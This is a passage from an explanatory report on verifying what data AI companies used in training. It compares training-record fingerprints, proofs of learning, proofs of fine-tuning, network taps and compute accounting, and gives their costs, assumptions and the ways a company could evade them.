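For text, outsiders can also search the record for a passage. The program computes a number for every run of consecutive tokens of a set length. If the length is three and the tokens are 4, 7, 2 and 9, the numbers could be 472 and 729, although the real calculation keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large prime. An author can compute the numbers for a passage and look for them in the record. If they are there, the company almost certainly declared the passage in a batch. If they aren't, no declared batch contained those exact words, although one might have contained a paraphrase.

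If the verifier has both the model and the training data, Liu and Sharma's method protects against undeclared data and against a false claim that the company left something out. If only the finished parameters are public, Liu and Sharma claim protection only against undeclared data.

They tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In the reference run, which used a 2.02-billion-parameter model on two graphics cards, the system increased running time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. They also tried to alter the behaviour of a 100-million-parameter model without changing its fingerprint, and the system detected every attempt they report.

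Because these replays cover only a random sample of steps, they are far more likely to detect extensive cheating than a single false step. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection when there is enough hidden data to corrupt a model on purpose, but a company with only one false step would have about a 99 per cent chance of going undetected.

The system also relies on several assumptions:

- The recording program runs on the company's own machine. In the practical version, scrambled code protects it, and Liu and Sharma assume that the company can't imitate the program, extract its code or change it without breaking the record. Their formal proof instead assumes a secure cryptographic link, such as a zero-knowledge proof that the program ran correctly.
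- The verifier has the starting parameters and can tell by inspection that the company hasn't hidden data in them.
- The training program is short. Otherwise the company could store a secret dataset inside the program itself and train on it without declaring a batch.
- Each run gets one attempt, and abandoning it counts as failure. A company that could restart freely might keep trying until the random checks missed its false steps.
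- The usual hashes and digital signatures are secure. The mathematical guarantee for the fingerprint also assumes exact arithmetic, so its reliability with rounded numbers rests on experiments.

### Comparing the methods

The overheads below come from different models and hardware, so they indicate only rough scale. All methods that use commitments depend on the security of the underlying cryptography.

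| Method | What it establishes | What the auditor must also trust | Cost | Largest tested model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of learning | The replayed parts of the record lead from one checkpoint to the next | That nobody can exploit the error tolerance | 6.1% of training time to check 5% of the passes | Image classifiers |
| *zkUnlearner* | The step is correct, a random draw picked the batch, and the company has flagged similar gradients | The one-time setup of the proof system | Under 1 second per step | Four hidden units |
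| Liao and colleagues | A fine-tuning step is correct for the committed data | The description of the data | 122–249 seconds per step | 13 billion parameters |
| Akgül and colleagues | Every fine-tuning step used listed data and stayed within the quotas | The source and licence labels | 16.8–31.2 seconds per step | Not reported |
| Liu and Sharma | The declared batches very probably produced the model | The recording program and the starting parameters | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | 2.02 billion parameters |

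*Training Witnesses* is the closest of these to a practical way to audit a whole pretraining run. Proofs of fine-tuning give much stronger assurance about each step, but they don't establish what the original model had already learned. If a company pretrains a model on pirated articles and then fine-tunes it on licensed ones, the proof of fine-tuning will still be valid.

### Data used outside the recorded run

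A company could produce a flawless record of training one model and then sell a different one. If the finished parameters are public, anyone can compare their hash with the one in the record. If the company keeps them secret, it can prove that an answer to a customer came from the recorded model, but producing the proof is also slow. Xia and colleagues cite a method that takes about 13 minutes to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters.

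If the company makes all the commitments, it could also fabricate a consistent set for a computation that never took place, as Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. They propose that auditors attach devices to the network cables between the company's machines to hash the traffic during training. When the company later proves a randomly chosen step, the proof has to match both the traffic and the commitments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also makes network taps the default way to collect evidence. The system it describes would normally evaluate random samples of that evidence in facilities with no outside connection, and might switch to zero-knowledge proofs if they improve enough.

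Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues designed their system for full pretraining and for the floating-point arithmetic that graphics cards use. They estimate it would add about 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, not counting the cost of making the proofs. The system is a blueprint with 13 unsolved research and engineering problems, and they expect a working proof of concept to take about three years. The taps would also miss traffic inside a single machine.

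To rule out a secret run on other machines, an auditor would have to account for all of the company's computing power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposed design for this accounting, which would support claims that certain training did not happen. If a company's chips could do 100 units of work in a month and the records account for 98, a second run of the same size is impossible. But fine-tuning takes far less computation than pretraining, so the other 2 units could still be enough to train the finished model on a few thousand undeclared photographs.
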